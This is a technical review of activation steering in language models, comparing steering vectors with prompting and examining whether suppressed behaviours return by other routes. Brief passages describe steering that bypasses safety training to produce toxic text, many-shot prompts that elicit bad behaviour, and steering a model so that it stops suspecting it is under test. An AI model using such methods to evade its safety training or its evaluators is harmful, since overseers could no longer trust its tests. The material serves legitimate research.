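| Steering strength | "fine" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

As steering gets stronger, "happy" becomes more likely and then less likely, because the probability of "ecstatic" grows faster and eventually displaces it. In the usable range, several suitable words share the probability, so the model can still write normal sentences. Beyond that range, the model picks the one or two tokens most typical of the concept at every step, whether or not they fit.

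Eleven real models broadly followed this pattern, including the rise and fall in the probability of individual words. In a full transformer, normalisation also means that a large enough αv outweighs everything else in the activation, so the output no longer depends on the prompt. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered towards sycophancy at a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "brilliant", "admiring" and "impeccable". For some concepts and layers, punctuation became most likely instead.

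In the simplified model, steering worsens ordinary text prediction by an amount that grows with the square of α near zero, so doubling a weak push roughly quadruples the harm. A usable range can exist because a small push does very little harm. The curves measured on web text had the same shape near zero. This result is about average prediction, so steering could still improve performance on a particular task, as it did when Cohen and colleagues used a learned logit bias for maths.

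In 2024, Anthropic found that steering Claude 3 Sonnet with factors between −5 and 5 did not significantly affect the abilities it tested. This usable range applies only to that model and that way of scaling features. Raj instead limits how far benchmark scores may fall and picks the steering strength that changes the behaviour most within that limit. The best strength also depends on the prompt, so some learned methods adjust the edit to each activation.

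### Why the effect varies from prompt to prompt

Early work mostly reported average effects, which hid a lot of variation. In 2024 Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors for 40 datasets on Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-chat. For each question, they measured the logit of the answer showing the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, and checked whether this difference rose with steering strength. On several datasets, it fell for almost half the questions. Vectors also tended to work less well when a system prompt or user instruction changed the setting, especially on Qwen.

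The next year Braun and colleagues studied steering for 36 behaviours on Llama-2-7B-chat, using 250 examples to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. On average, steering shifted the model towards the intended behaviour, but it had the opposite effect on about a third of all test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. A shift in the wrong direction doesn't always change the answer, because the model may still choose an option that was much more probable before steering.

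Some of the failures come from the answer format. Tan and colleagues found that many vectors worked better when the target answer had a particular letter, or was "Yes" instead of "No", even though they had balanced these in the examples. If a vector mainly pushes the model towards one letter, as happened with SmolLM3-3B, it moves the answers to half the questions in a balanced test the wrong way. It can do better only if the later layers match the behaviour to the correct letter on each question, which may not have happened on the datasets with failure rates near 50%.

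A vector also works poorly when the behaviour has no single direction. If the activations for one pair of examples differ by (1, 4) and those for another differ by (1, −4), the average difference is (1, 0), which is nearly at right angles to both. Braun and colleagues found that vectors worked better when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. Braun's longer treatment of the study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), concludes that a straight line is often too simple an approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found the link between separation and steerability in several model families, so a developer can use the separation to screen out weak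 vectors before deploying them.

Stronger steering doesn't solve the problem of prompts that resist it. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. Raising the strength to 8 almost always moved the logits, but many of the answers became incoherent or went off topic.

Success on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to free text either. Raj steered four models both towards and away from hallucination, using vectors and strengths that had passed a multiple-choice test. A judge model scored their open-ended answers from 0 to 4 for hallucination. The average score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with steering in either direction.

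### Why a readable direction may not steer

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. Steering along the direction that a good probe uses may not work, because the probe only shows that the information is present, and the later layers may not use it in that form. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes this point by distinguishing between what researchers can read in the activations and what drives the model's choices.

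*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared the two kinds of direction on Llama-3.1-70B. A probe perfectly separated the model's activations at headings that introduced code from those at headings that introduced reasoning. Steering along the probe's direction left an average of 1.24 tool uses per problem, while steering along the difference between the two groups' average activations, scaled to the same length, left 0.24. A probe can separate the groups using a small, consistent difference that has little influence on the output, whereas the difference of averages includes the whole shift between them.

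The best layer for reading a property can be the wrong layer for changing it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) suggests that, in models that handle several kinds of media, probes work best once the representation is complete, while steering works best slightly earlier, before the model's choice of word is fixed. One of the models it studied, MiniCPM, did not fit this account well, because its best steering layer came late even though the information was present early.

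A vector can also steer a model towards an answer that is hard to read from its middle layers. One way to read them, the logit lens, applies the model's output matrix to a middle layer to see which words score highest. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that adding a vector made a Llama model give the first letter of a word correctly 96% of the time, but the logit lens recovered the answer from the middle of the network only 5% of the time. A developer who tested only vectors that the logit lens could read would have missed this one.

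### Transfer to reasoning models

Most steering studies use models that answer straight away. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought first, and a vector that works on an ordinary model may have little effect on them. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but was trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. They used questions that invite common errors of judgement, such as ignoring base rates, and steered along a probe's direction from just before the answer began.

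On the ordinary model, the share of tempting wrong answers ranged from 31% to 69% depending on the strength and sign of the steering, and every answer stayed coherent. On the reasoning model, the same method produced no steady trend at any of the four layers tested. At the one layer for which Liu and Sreedhar report a range, the share varied by only five percentage points across all strengths. The reasoning model's activations still contained information about the difference between the two kinds of answer, since a probe could detect it.

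One possible reason is that the direction changes as the model reasons. Liu and Sreedhar found signs that the separation between the two kinds of answer shifts during the chain of thought. If so, a direction measured before the first word would soon be out of date. The strength of the push may also have been wrong for the second model, because they did not recalibrate it. They limit their conclusion to a fixed, uncalibrated push along a probe's direction, and leave open whether steering would work if it changed during the reasoning or acted on several layers at once.

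## Does direct intervention control behaviour better than a prompt?

On the small open-weight models that researchers have tested most, a well-written prompt usually produces the wanted behaviour more reliably than most steering methods and does less damage to the rest of the answer. Some recent steering methods learn to copy what a prompt does to the activations, and they can produce a stronger effect than the prompt, though with larger side effects. Steering can match prompting on broad personality traits but does much worse at imitating particular people. Using a steering vector and a prompt together often gives more control than using either alone.

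### How prompting became the baseline

Before 2025, researchers mostly tested steering on a few behaviours at a time. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 500. They tried to make Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters include a given concept in their answers to ordinary requests. The concepts ranged from the Golden Gate Bridge to errors in computer code.

For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. For most steering methods, they built a vector from 144 labelled examples. They tried 14 steering strengths on five requests, kept the best strength and scored it on five other requests. The score was the harmonic mean described earlier, on a scale from 0 to 2.

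Prompting averaged 0.89 across the two layers tested in each model. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, trains its vector to make the example answers more likely, and it scored 0.54. A plain difference of averages scored 0.24 and SAE features scored 0.17. Prompting also improved most with the larger model, rising from about 0.7 to 1.07, while ReFT-r1 did not improve. With every steering method, stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the request.

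GPT-4o-mini, the judge that produced these scores, agrees only moderately with human raters. When five people rated 30 steered answers each, the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58. The people's scores correlated with one another at 0.57, so the difficulty of the rating itself accounts for much of the disagreement. Errors by the judge are unlikely to explain gaps as large as the one between prompting and a plain steering vector, but small gaps between methods are less reliable.

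SAE features scored low partly because the researchers chose a feature for each concept using labels from an automatic pipeline, which often describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled the features with a supervised method. Their SAEs performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. But LoRA averaged only about 0.6 in Wu and colleagues' tests, so SAEs that matched it would still be well behind prompting.

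Methods that train the intervention have since scored higher than prompting on AxBench. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* reached 0.89 on the 9-billion-parameter model with a single trained vector. HyperSteer, which uses a second network to produce a vector from a description of the concept, scored slightly higher than the prompt on both models. *Steer Like the LLM* reports the highest scores, for A-PSR, which learns to imitate prompts. The table gives the scores for interventions on layer 20, except for A-PSR, which edits every layer.

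| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Difference of averages | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| HyperSteer | 0.74 | 1.09 |
| A-PSR | 0.87 | 1.12 |

A-PSR's lead depends on how the benchmark combines its three scores. On the smaller model, A-PSR scored higher than the prompt for expressing the concept (1.06 against 0.72) but lower for relevance (1.43 against 1.76). The benchmark takes the harmonic mean of the three scores, which depends mostly on the lowest, so raising the weak concept score improved the total by more than the loss of relevance reduced it. The trade-off was better on the larger model, where A-PSR gained 0.15 in expression and lost 0.12 in relevance.

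### Counting more of the side effects

AxBench doesn't show whether a steered model still knows facts, solves maths problems or refuses dangerous requests. Yang and colleagues built a test suite called SteerScope to find out. It covers 23 methods, including two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma-2 models. One of its 15 metrics is how clearly the answer expresses the concept. Three more cover other languages and dependence on training data, and the remaining eleven measure side effects:

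- relevance and fluency
- knowledge, language understanding, maths and instruction following
- truthfulness
- two measures of social bias
- harmful answers to dangerous requests, and refusals of harmless ones

The researchers ran the cheaper tests on all 500 concepts and the expensive ones on 50. For each metric, they calculated how much worse the model became as a share of the metric's range:

side effect = (score without intervention − score with intervention) / range of the metric

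They reversed the sign for metrics where a high score is bad, such as bias, and averaged the eleven results with equal weight. A composite of 0.10 means the model lost an average of ten percentage points of the available range per metric.

In SteerScope, no activation method at any strength tested beat the prompt on either model without a larger composite side effect. A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 points out of a possible 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Methods that train the intervention generally had a better trade-off between concept expression and side effects than those that only average or decompose activations.

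A separate test on the smaller model shows the pattern in detail. It covered 50 concepts, with 20 English requests for each. In all three columns, the result is compared with the unmodified model on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

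The plain steering vector did worse than the prompt in every column. On the smaller model, A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt by 0.35 points but lost 0.37 more points of relevance. On the larger model, it expressed the concept more strongly by 0.33 points and lost only 0.16 more points of relevance. A-PSR also beat the prompt on the AxBench-style combined score on both models in these tests.

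A blunter prompt can also provide some of A-PSR's extra strength. Yang and colleagues tested a fixed instruction to include the concept in every answer "even if it is not related to the question". On the larger model, the instruction raised concept expression by 1.45 points, slightly more than A-PSR's 1.41, but relevance fell by 0.51 points, compared with 0.20 for A-PSR. A developer can therefore strengthen an effect by rewriting the prompt, but not in even steps and not on every model. On the smaller model, the blunt instruction was less effective than the carefully written prompt.

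### What the comparison leaves open

In the SteerScope result, A-PSR produces more of the concept than the prompt does, but it also does more harm. A developer who needs the concept in nearly every answer might accept the extra losses and choose A-PSR.

Weighting the side effects equally makes little difference to the comparison. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked, for each set, whether any other method had both stronger expression and smaller side effects than the prompt. When every set of weights was equally likely, more than 99.8% of draws produced no such method. When they favoured sets that put most of the weight on a few metrics, the figure fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects could therefore find a method that beats the prompt on both expression and side effects, and should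 test for those effects directly.

Efficacy and relevance conflict partly because of the task. The methods have to bring a concept into answers where it often doesn't belong, so expressing it more strongly tends to pull the answer off the subject. Reducing flattery needn't involve the same conflict, because an answer can become more candid and stay just as relevant. A-PSR's loss of relevance is therefore a poor predictor of how much changing an assistant's manner would harm its answers.

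The choice of layer also puts some methods at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer method at layer 20, about 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one. In AxBench, the difference of averages scored 0.30 at layer 10 of the smaller model and 0.18 at layer 20. A better layer would probably have helped the simple vectors, though even 0.30 is less than half the prompt's score. A-PSR edits all layers, so its result wouldn't have changed.

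The largest uncertainty is about model size, because two small models from one family can't establish a trend. Prompting and A-PSR both worked better on the larger model. A more capable model might follow instructions better or tolerate edits better, but these figures don't show which effect would be larger.

Prompts also worked almost as well for requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish as for requests in English. They kept 100% of their English gain in the combined score on the smaller model and 95% on the larger one. A-PSR kept 92% and 96%, and HyperSteer kept 57% and 76%. Steered models usually expressed the concept in the other languages, but their answers were less relevant and less fluent than in English.

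Prompts also don't need labelled examples. When Yang and colleagues gave A-PSR only 24 examples per concept instead of 144, it raised the combined score on the smaller model by an average of 0.63, compared with 0.79 for the prompt. On the larger model, the average gains were 0.91 and 1.06. A-PSR's lead on the AxBench-style score therefore depends on having enough data, and a developer who wants a new behaviour and has only a few dozen examples would do better to write a prompt.

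### Learning to push as a prompt does

A-PSR stands for a "prompt steering replacement" that acts on all layers. Its design comes from measuring what a prompt does inside the model. Heyman and Vandeputte, in *Steer Like the LLM*, first have a model write a response under a prompt, such as one that encourages flattery. They then run the same response through the model with and without that prompt and subtract the activations at each token:

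effect of the prompt at a token = activation with the prompt − activation without it

The effect of steering is very uneven across tokens. In a sycophantic answer from Llama-3.2-3B, it was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. The largest effects tended to come at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from flattery. This makes sense because once a model has written "I completely agree", little remains to be decided until the next clause, though a fixed vector is still applied to every word in between.

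The replacement method learns a direction v and a rule for how hard to push at each token:

h′ = h + α × s(h) × v

s(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

Here w and b are learned, and α is the overall steering strength. If α is 1 and w · h + b is 1.5 at the start of a sentence, the method adds 1.5v there. If w · h + b is −0.4 in the middle of a set phrase, the method adds nothing. Training adjusts v, w and b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. The researchers leave out responses where the prompt failed or the text was incoherent, so steering may do better than the prompt it imitates.

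They tested whether the method could make the model show more of three traits (sycophancy, "evil" and hallucination). To compare methods fairly, they adjusted each one's strength until its answers were as coherent as those produced with the prompt. The table shows the average trait score out of 100 at that level of coherence.

| Model | Prompt | Difference of averages, one layer | Trained fixed vectors, all layers | A-PSR |
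|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 28.9 | 95.8 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 30.2 | 91.3 | 96.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 34.8 | 83.6 | 83.9 |

A-PSR beat the prompt on all three models, by 12 points on Qwen but by only about one point on the two Llama models, where the prompt left little room for improvement. The plain difference of averages, the method used in most earlier steering studies, did far worse than the prompt on all three models.

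Varying the strength from token to token explains only part of the improvement. Fixed vectors did almost as well when the researchers trained them on the prompt's activations and applied them at every layer. Varying the strength helped much more when only one layer was edited, raising the score on Llama-3.1-8B from 50.1 to 74.7. One reason may be that later layers can partly correct an edit that has the same strength at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a fixed vector made activations at the edited layer less similar to the prompted ones than no steering did, but that the similarity increased in later layers.

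A-PSR closely imitated the original prompt. For sycophancy on Llama-3.2-3B, it produced activations from layer 10 onwards that were closer to the original prompt's than those produced by a paraphrase of that prompt.

These results are compatible with SteerScope's. A-PSR beats the prompt on the AxBench score in both studies. The trait tests held coherence equal, but they didn't measure knowledge, maths or refusals, and the judge was told to ignore whether an answer was correct. A steered model could therefore match the prompted model's coherence while making more factual errors, which is the kind of loss SteerScope tests for. The two studies also used different behaviours, and it is easier to give a relevant answer while expressing a personality trait than while expressing a random concept.

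Heyman and Vandeputte's own results on IFEval, the test of formatting and similar instructions, were less favourable to steering. On Gemma-2-9B, a prompt produced the required format or language 85.7% of the time, against 71.9% for the best steering method. One reason is that some instructions contain a detail, such as the number of sections to write, and a single direction for "use sections" cannot specify how many. When the researchers left those instructions out, one version of A-PSR did better than prompting on three of the four models, including 78.8% against 67.6% on Phi-3-mini, but prompting still did better on Gemma-2-9B.

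### Personality, knowledge and style

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering and prompting for 50 behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B to test how much the result depends on the behaviour. Each steering vector was a difference between average activations, computed from 200 examples and added at layer 15. Each prompt only told the model who or what it was. GPT-4.1 scored how well the answers showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

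| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak's explanation is that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply knowledge. A model can sound extraverted in a similar way in almost any answer. To play Marie Curie convincingly, it has to talk about radium in one answer and her childhood in Warsaw in another, but a fixed vector adds the same thing to both. A prompt containing her name lets the model retrieve whatever the question calls for.

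The explanation fits the scores, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, and steering also did badly at imitating a pirate, which takes little factual knowledge. A broader explanation fits better: a fixed vector works when the behaviour affects every answer in much the same way and fails when the right words depend heavily on the question. If so, a method that adapts its edit to the context, such as HyperSteer or A-PSR, might do better at impersonation, but Bas and Novak tested only fixed vectors.

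Even on personality traits, where steering led by 2.9 points, steered answers were much less relevant and coherent than prompted ones. Across all trials, they scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted answers scored around 80 and 88. The judge scored the trait separately, so an answer could show plenty of extraversion and still ignore the question. Relevance and coherence both fell steeply as the vector got stronger, so these averages may include settings that a developer would reject, but they still make it hard to call steering's small lead an advantage.

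Steering raised the score for hallucination, one of the misaligned behaviours, by more than 60 points over prompting. Bas and Novak treat this as evidence that hallucination is easy to bring out. But a vector that damages the text can also make the model produce false or unfounded statements. Raj found that hallucination scores rose with steering in either direction, so a high score doesn't prove that the vector controls hallucination in particular.

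In tests of style, steering reliably produced double spacing, but it often did worse than a prompt at making the model write in capital letters. When a developer can state a rule exactly, prompting is generally safer, and a program can check whether the model followed the rule.

### Using a prompt and a vector together

Developers can combine steering with prompting. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested steering, prompting and both together on summaries of conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and tried to control the summaries' topic, sentiment, reading level and toxicity.

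On the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, steering gave a wider range of control than prompting. The average sentiment score of a summary was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt that encouraged optimism. With a steering vector, it was 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. Prompting was better at making the language more complex. Both methods were more effective in larger models, but prompting improved more and matched steering.

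Prompting had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries, but strong steering damaged them in two stages. The model first invented facts that suited the vector, such as good news to support a cheerful tone, and then repeated a few associated words. It invented facts more often when the vector changed sentiment than when it changed reading level. A summary with invented facts can still read fluently. Larger models stayed coherent and accurate at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones.

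Combining a steering vector with a matching prompt gave stronger control than either alone, and let the developer use a weaker vector. With Gemma 3 12B, shifting sentiment by about 0.5 required a steering strength of roughly 1.5 without a matching prompt, but only 0.5 with one. The combination gave the best balance between control and quality at moderate strengths, though its advantage shrank at high strengths. It also bypassed some of the models' safety training. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, summaries became strongly toxic at moderate steering strengths only when the prompt also encouraged toxicity.

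The IFEval results in *Steer Like the LLM* show the same benefit. Adding a learned single-layer intervention to the prompt raised the share of instructions followed on every model:

| Model | Prompt alone | Prompt and steering | Change in coherence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5% | 89.8% | −2.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8% | 83.2% | −4.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 85.5% | −6.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7% | 93.1% | −0.2 |

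The gain was large where the prompt alone had often failed, and the downside was smallest on the model that was already best at following instructions. When a good prompt proves unreliable, the evidence therefore supports adding a weak vector more than replacing the prompt. But neither study measured all the side effects that SteerScope covers.

### Why the two methods add up

The belief account from Bigelow and colleagues offers an explanation, since it treats both methods as adding to the log odds of a behaviour. Suppose the log odds start at −3, a probability of 5%, and a prompt and a steering vector each add 2. Either one alone raises the probability to 27%, while both together raise it to 73%. The combined increase is larger than the two separate increases added together because probabilities change fastest near even odds. Once the behaviour is almost certain, a stronger push barely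 raises its probability but can do more damage.

The full equation also predicts how many examples of a behaviour a prompt must contain before the model is more likely than not to follow them:

log odds = b + a × m + c × Nᵖ

Here b is the starting log odds, m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The researchers fit a, c and p to the model's behaviour. The power p is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. If b is −6, a and c are 1, and p is 0.5, an unsteered model reaches even odds at 36 examples, because the square root of 36 is 6. Steering towards the behaviour with strength 2 lowers the number to 16, and steering against it with the same strength raises it to 64.

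For five personas on Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted turning points correlated at 0.97 with the actual ones. These predictions are useful for safety because an attacker can fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour until the model produces the behaviour too. Steering against the behaviour raises the number of examples needed, but according to the equation, a long enough prompt still elicits it.

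The evidence covers only part of what this account claims. The persona tests used yes-or-no questions, and their prompts contained examples of answers rather than instructions like those in AxBench. The equation describes average behaviour, so it can't predict which individual questions a vector will backfire on. It also fails when the steering is very strong, and the vectors had no clear effect on one model, Phi-4-mini.

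### Beliefs that an instruction may not change

On the belief account, a prompt could be the wrong tool for a developer who wants to know how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect that it is being tested. The model may treat "this is not a test" in the prompt as a sign of a test, because people rarely write that in ordinary use. A steering vector could in principle lower the model's belief that it is in a test without adding text for it to interpret.

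Bigelow and colleagues didn't study beliefs of this kind, and such an experiment would be hard to interpret. A vector built from test conversations and real ones might also capture differences in topic and style. If the steered model then behaved worse, it might have stopped suspecting a test, but the vector might also have made it less cautious or damaged its reasoning. Developers could check for general damage by repeating the test with random vectors of the same length. To separate suspicion from caution, they would need another comparison, such as steering with a vector for caution alone to see whether it produces the same change.

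## Do suppressed behaviours come back by another route?

If a developer bans "Yes", the model may open with "You're right" and agree with the user anyway. People sometimes generalise from cases like this and say that models tend to route around interventions. That phrase covers four separate claims, some much better supported than others. A behaviour can also survive without rerouting, because the intervention was too weak or targeted only part of the behaviour. The table shows how to distinguish these cases from rerouting.

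| Claim | What would show it | What incomplete suppression looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers compensate within one forward pass | A later component supports the behaviour more after the edit than before | The other components contribute what they always did |
| Another word carries the banned meaning | The banned word disappears and substitutes become more common | The word itself still appears, perhaps in a form the ban missed |
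| The model corrects itself later in the text | The answer first follows the intervention, then turns back while the intervention is still on | The intervention has little effect from the first word |
| The tendency reappears in a different form | The other form becomes more common than it was before the intervention | The other form was just as common before |

Each test needs the unmodified model as a baseline. If a model stops writing "Great question" but accepts the user's mistakes, that counts as rerouting only if it accepts more of them than the unmodified model did.

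### Compensation by later layers

The oldest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers removed part of a model and the output changed less than they expected. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model complete 1,209 factual statements, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured how much it added directly to the logit of the model's top answer. They then ablated the layer by swapping in its output from a different prompt, and measured how far the logit fell, including the effect of any changes in the later layers' outputs. If a layer adds 10 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 3, the later layers have made up 7.

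When an attention layer in the middle of the network was removed, later layers made up for about 70% of the loss. Some of this came from later attention layers that contributed more than before, which is called the Hydra effect after the monster that grew new heads. The rest came from late multi-layer perceptrons, which normally push down the top answer's logit but did so less after the removal. The developers hadn't used dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, so training with missing parts can't explain the result.

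Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found this compensation, known as self-repair, in several model families, but it was partial and very noisy. For the same head, the rest of the model might compensate for almost none of its lost effect at one token and more than all of it at another.

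Rushing and Nanda also found that normalisation causes some of the self-repair. Removing an attention head usually makes the residual stream a little smaller. The normalisation before the logits divides by that size, so the contributions of the remaining components become a little larger. If the size falls by 2%, an existing logit of 15 rises by about 0.3, even though no other component has changed its output. They estimate that this effect accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, and treat the figure as a rough indication.

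Another part of the apparent repair came from a small number of neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, activated by the head's output, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. An observer who expected a fall of 1 would conclude that the model had repaired 70% of the damage, even though no other component has taken over the head's work. Rushing and Nanda warned that other cases might also be by-products of putting a model into states that no input produces.

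Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that counterweights of this kind explain self-repair much more generally. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the true-or-false signal. Instead of only removing that signal, they varied it from its normal strength, through zero, to its opposite. A backup component that switches on when the signal disappears would show a flat line and then a jump. Most of the later components they tested followed a sloping line instead:

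contribution = a + γ × signal strength

The signal strength is 1 in the unmodified model, 0 when researchers remove the signal and −1 when they reverse it. A counterweight has a negative γ. If a is 0.5 and γ is −2, the component contributes −1.5 at strength 1, 0.5 at strength 0 and 2.5 at strength −1. The component follows the same rule in all three cases, although its change from a negative to a positive contribution can look like a response to the intervention.

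Of 81 later directions, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. The size of the slope could also be partly predicted from the model's weights before any intervention. In GPT-2 Small, on the task where researchers had first reported "backup" heads, seven of the ten attention heads that could respond followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

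This is good evidence that some apparent repair isn't a reaction to damage. But it comes from one true-or-false task, with the result read at a single answer token. Ahmad and colleagues also chose their 81 directions for promoting or suppressing words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. They didn't test the Chinchilla model, and their explanation may not account for all of its compensation.

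If counterweights respond in proportion, a developer can estimate how much of an edit they will cancel and strengthen the edit to compensate. But steering often pushes a signal past neutral, and the counterweights may then start to push the other way. In all four models, the components that had opposed the original answer supported it once the reversed signal was strong enough.

None of these experiments tried to remove a habit from a model's answers. Later layers can also change a steering edit without undoing it. In Heyman and Vandeputte's work, those layers moved steered activations closer to the ones a prompt produces, as the developer wanted.

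### Features that stay readable after suppression

A model may still contain information it has stopped expressing. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied this in *Hidden, Not Deleted* using tiny autoencoders, networks that compress 16 input features into 4 numbers and then reconstruct them. They trained each network to stop reporting one feature, B, and tested whether B's presence in the input could still be detected from the output. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

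In 100 networks where B shared an axis with another feature, the score was 0.505 after suppression. Restoring only the bias on B's output to its earlier value raised the score to 0.815. The signal had remained after suppression, just below the level at which the output switches on. The recovery was far from complete, since at a threshold that allowed about 1% false alarms, the restored output recognised only 35.5% of inputs containing B.

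A different edit made B's output much larger but lowered the score to 0.159, because the output now rose most when B was absent. In a test using only inputs containing B, this would have looked like a recovery. Researchers could make the same mistake with language models, so if a model agrees more after a change, they also need to check that it isn't agreeing with everything.

When training could also change how the network compressed its inputs, restoring the bias no longer helped, and a linear probe did little better than guessing. A more flexible probe still scored 0.722, but its score fell when the researchers added a little noise to the activations. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

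Samanta and colleagues say that their results don't establish that language models behave the same way. They also suppressed the feature by training, while steering and logit bias don't change the weights. A steered model still contains the behaviour, because switching the steering off brings it back. Rerouting would mean that the behaviour returns while the steering is on, and finding a readable feature doesn't show that this happens. In the autoencoders, B came back only after the old bias was restored.

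Prompts raise the same question, because an instruction not to mention something has to name it. Psychologists call the human version the white bear effect, after an experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear found it hard to stop. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) tested 17 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. For instance, they asked the model to describe an arctic environment and either said nothing about white bears, told it to include one, or told it not to mention one. They then used probes to estimate how strongly the concept was present in the activations.

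Forbidden concepts were much easier to detect than unmentioned ones. Averaged over all tokens at the first layer, where the difference was largest, the probe's score was 0.16 when the concept wasn't mentioned and 0.79 when it was forbidden. Across the whole network, forbidden concepts were usually less detectable than requested ones, so the ban didn't produce the rebound seen in people. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B showed the same order when the prompt described the forbidden concept without naming it.

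Much of this is unsurprising, because the prompt contains the words "white bear" and an average over all its tokens includes them. Describing the animal as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" avoids the words but still identifies the animal. At the last token, which matters most for what the model writes next, the difference peaked at layer 3 and then shrank, as one would expect if the model first identifies what the instruction refers to and then follows it.

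The answers contained little sign of the forbidden concepts. The model named the concept in 48.3% of answers when told to include it, in 10.0% when the prompt said nothing about it and in none when the prompt forbade it. The true rate under a ban may be above zero, because Ramnauth and Scassellati write that they excluded answers containing the forbidden concept from their analyses of suppression. Answers written under a ban were slightly closer in meaning to the concept than answers to prompts that never raised it, by 0.012 on a similarity scale. When told not to mention self-harm, for example, models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. The experiment doesn't show that this small drift towards related subjects happened because the concept was readable in the activations.

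### Another word for the same thing

Substitution is easiest to see with a logit bias. In a 2024 post on OpenAI's developer forum, xiao.lu described banning "online" in a customer-service tool. GPT-4o-mini then wrote in a chat summary that the customer wanted to connect "via an онлайн chat", using the Russian word. The language varied between runs. Another user who banned "experience" got the word in Korean, Chinese and Spanish.

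Telling the model to answer in English didn't help, and one version of that instruction made the model answer entirely in Spanish. Other users said that different OpenAI models rephrased the sentence instead. These are anecdotes about one old model, but they do show substitution, since the banned tokens disappeared and a word with the same meaning took their place.

Another reply in the thread describes a case of incomplete suppression that looks similar. A user asked GPT-4o to say "Hello World" and banned both tokens, and the model wrote "hello, world!" in lower case. When the user banned those tokens as well, it wrote "Hello World" again, using tokens that weren't on the list. The user had banned only some of the tokens that can produce the phrase.

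Banning whole phrases avoids some of these gaps. *Antislop* (2025) presents a program that lets the model write freely and watches for phrases on a list, such as "voice barely above a whisper", or for patterns such as "It's not X, it's Y". When one appears, the program goes back to its first token, lowers that token's probability and lets the model try again:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

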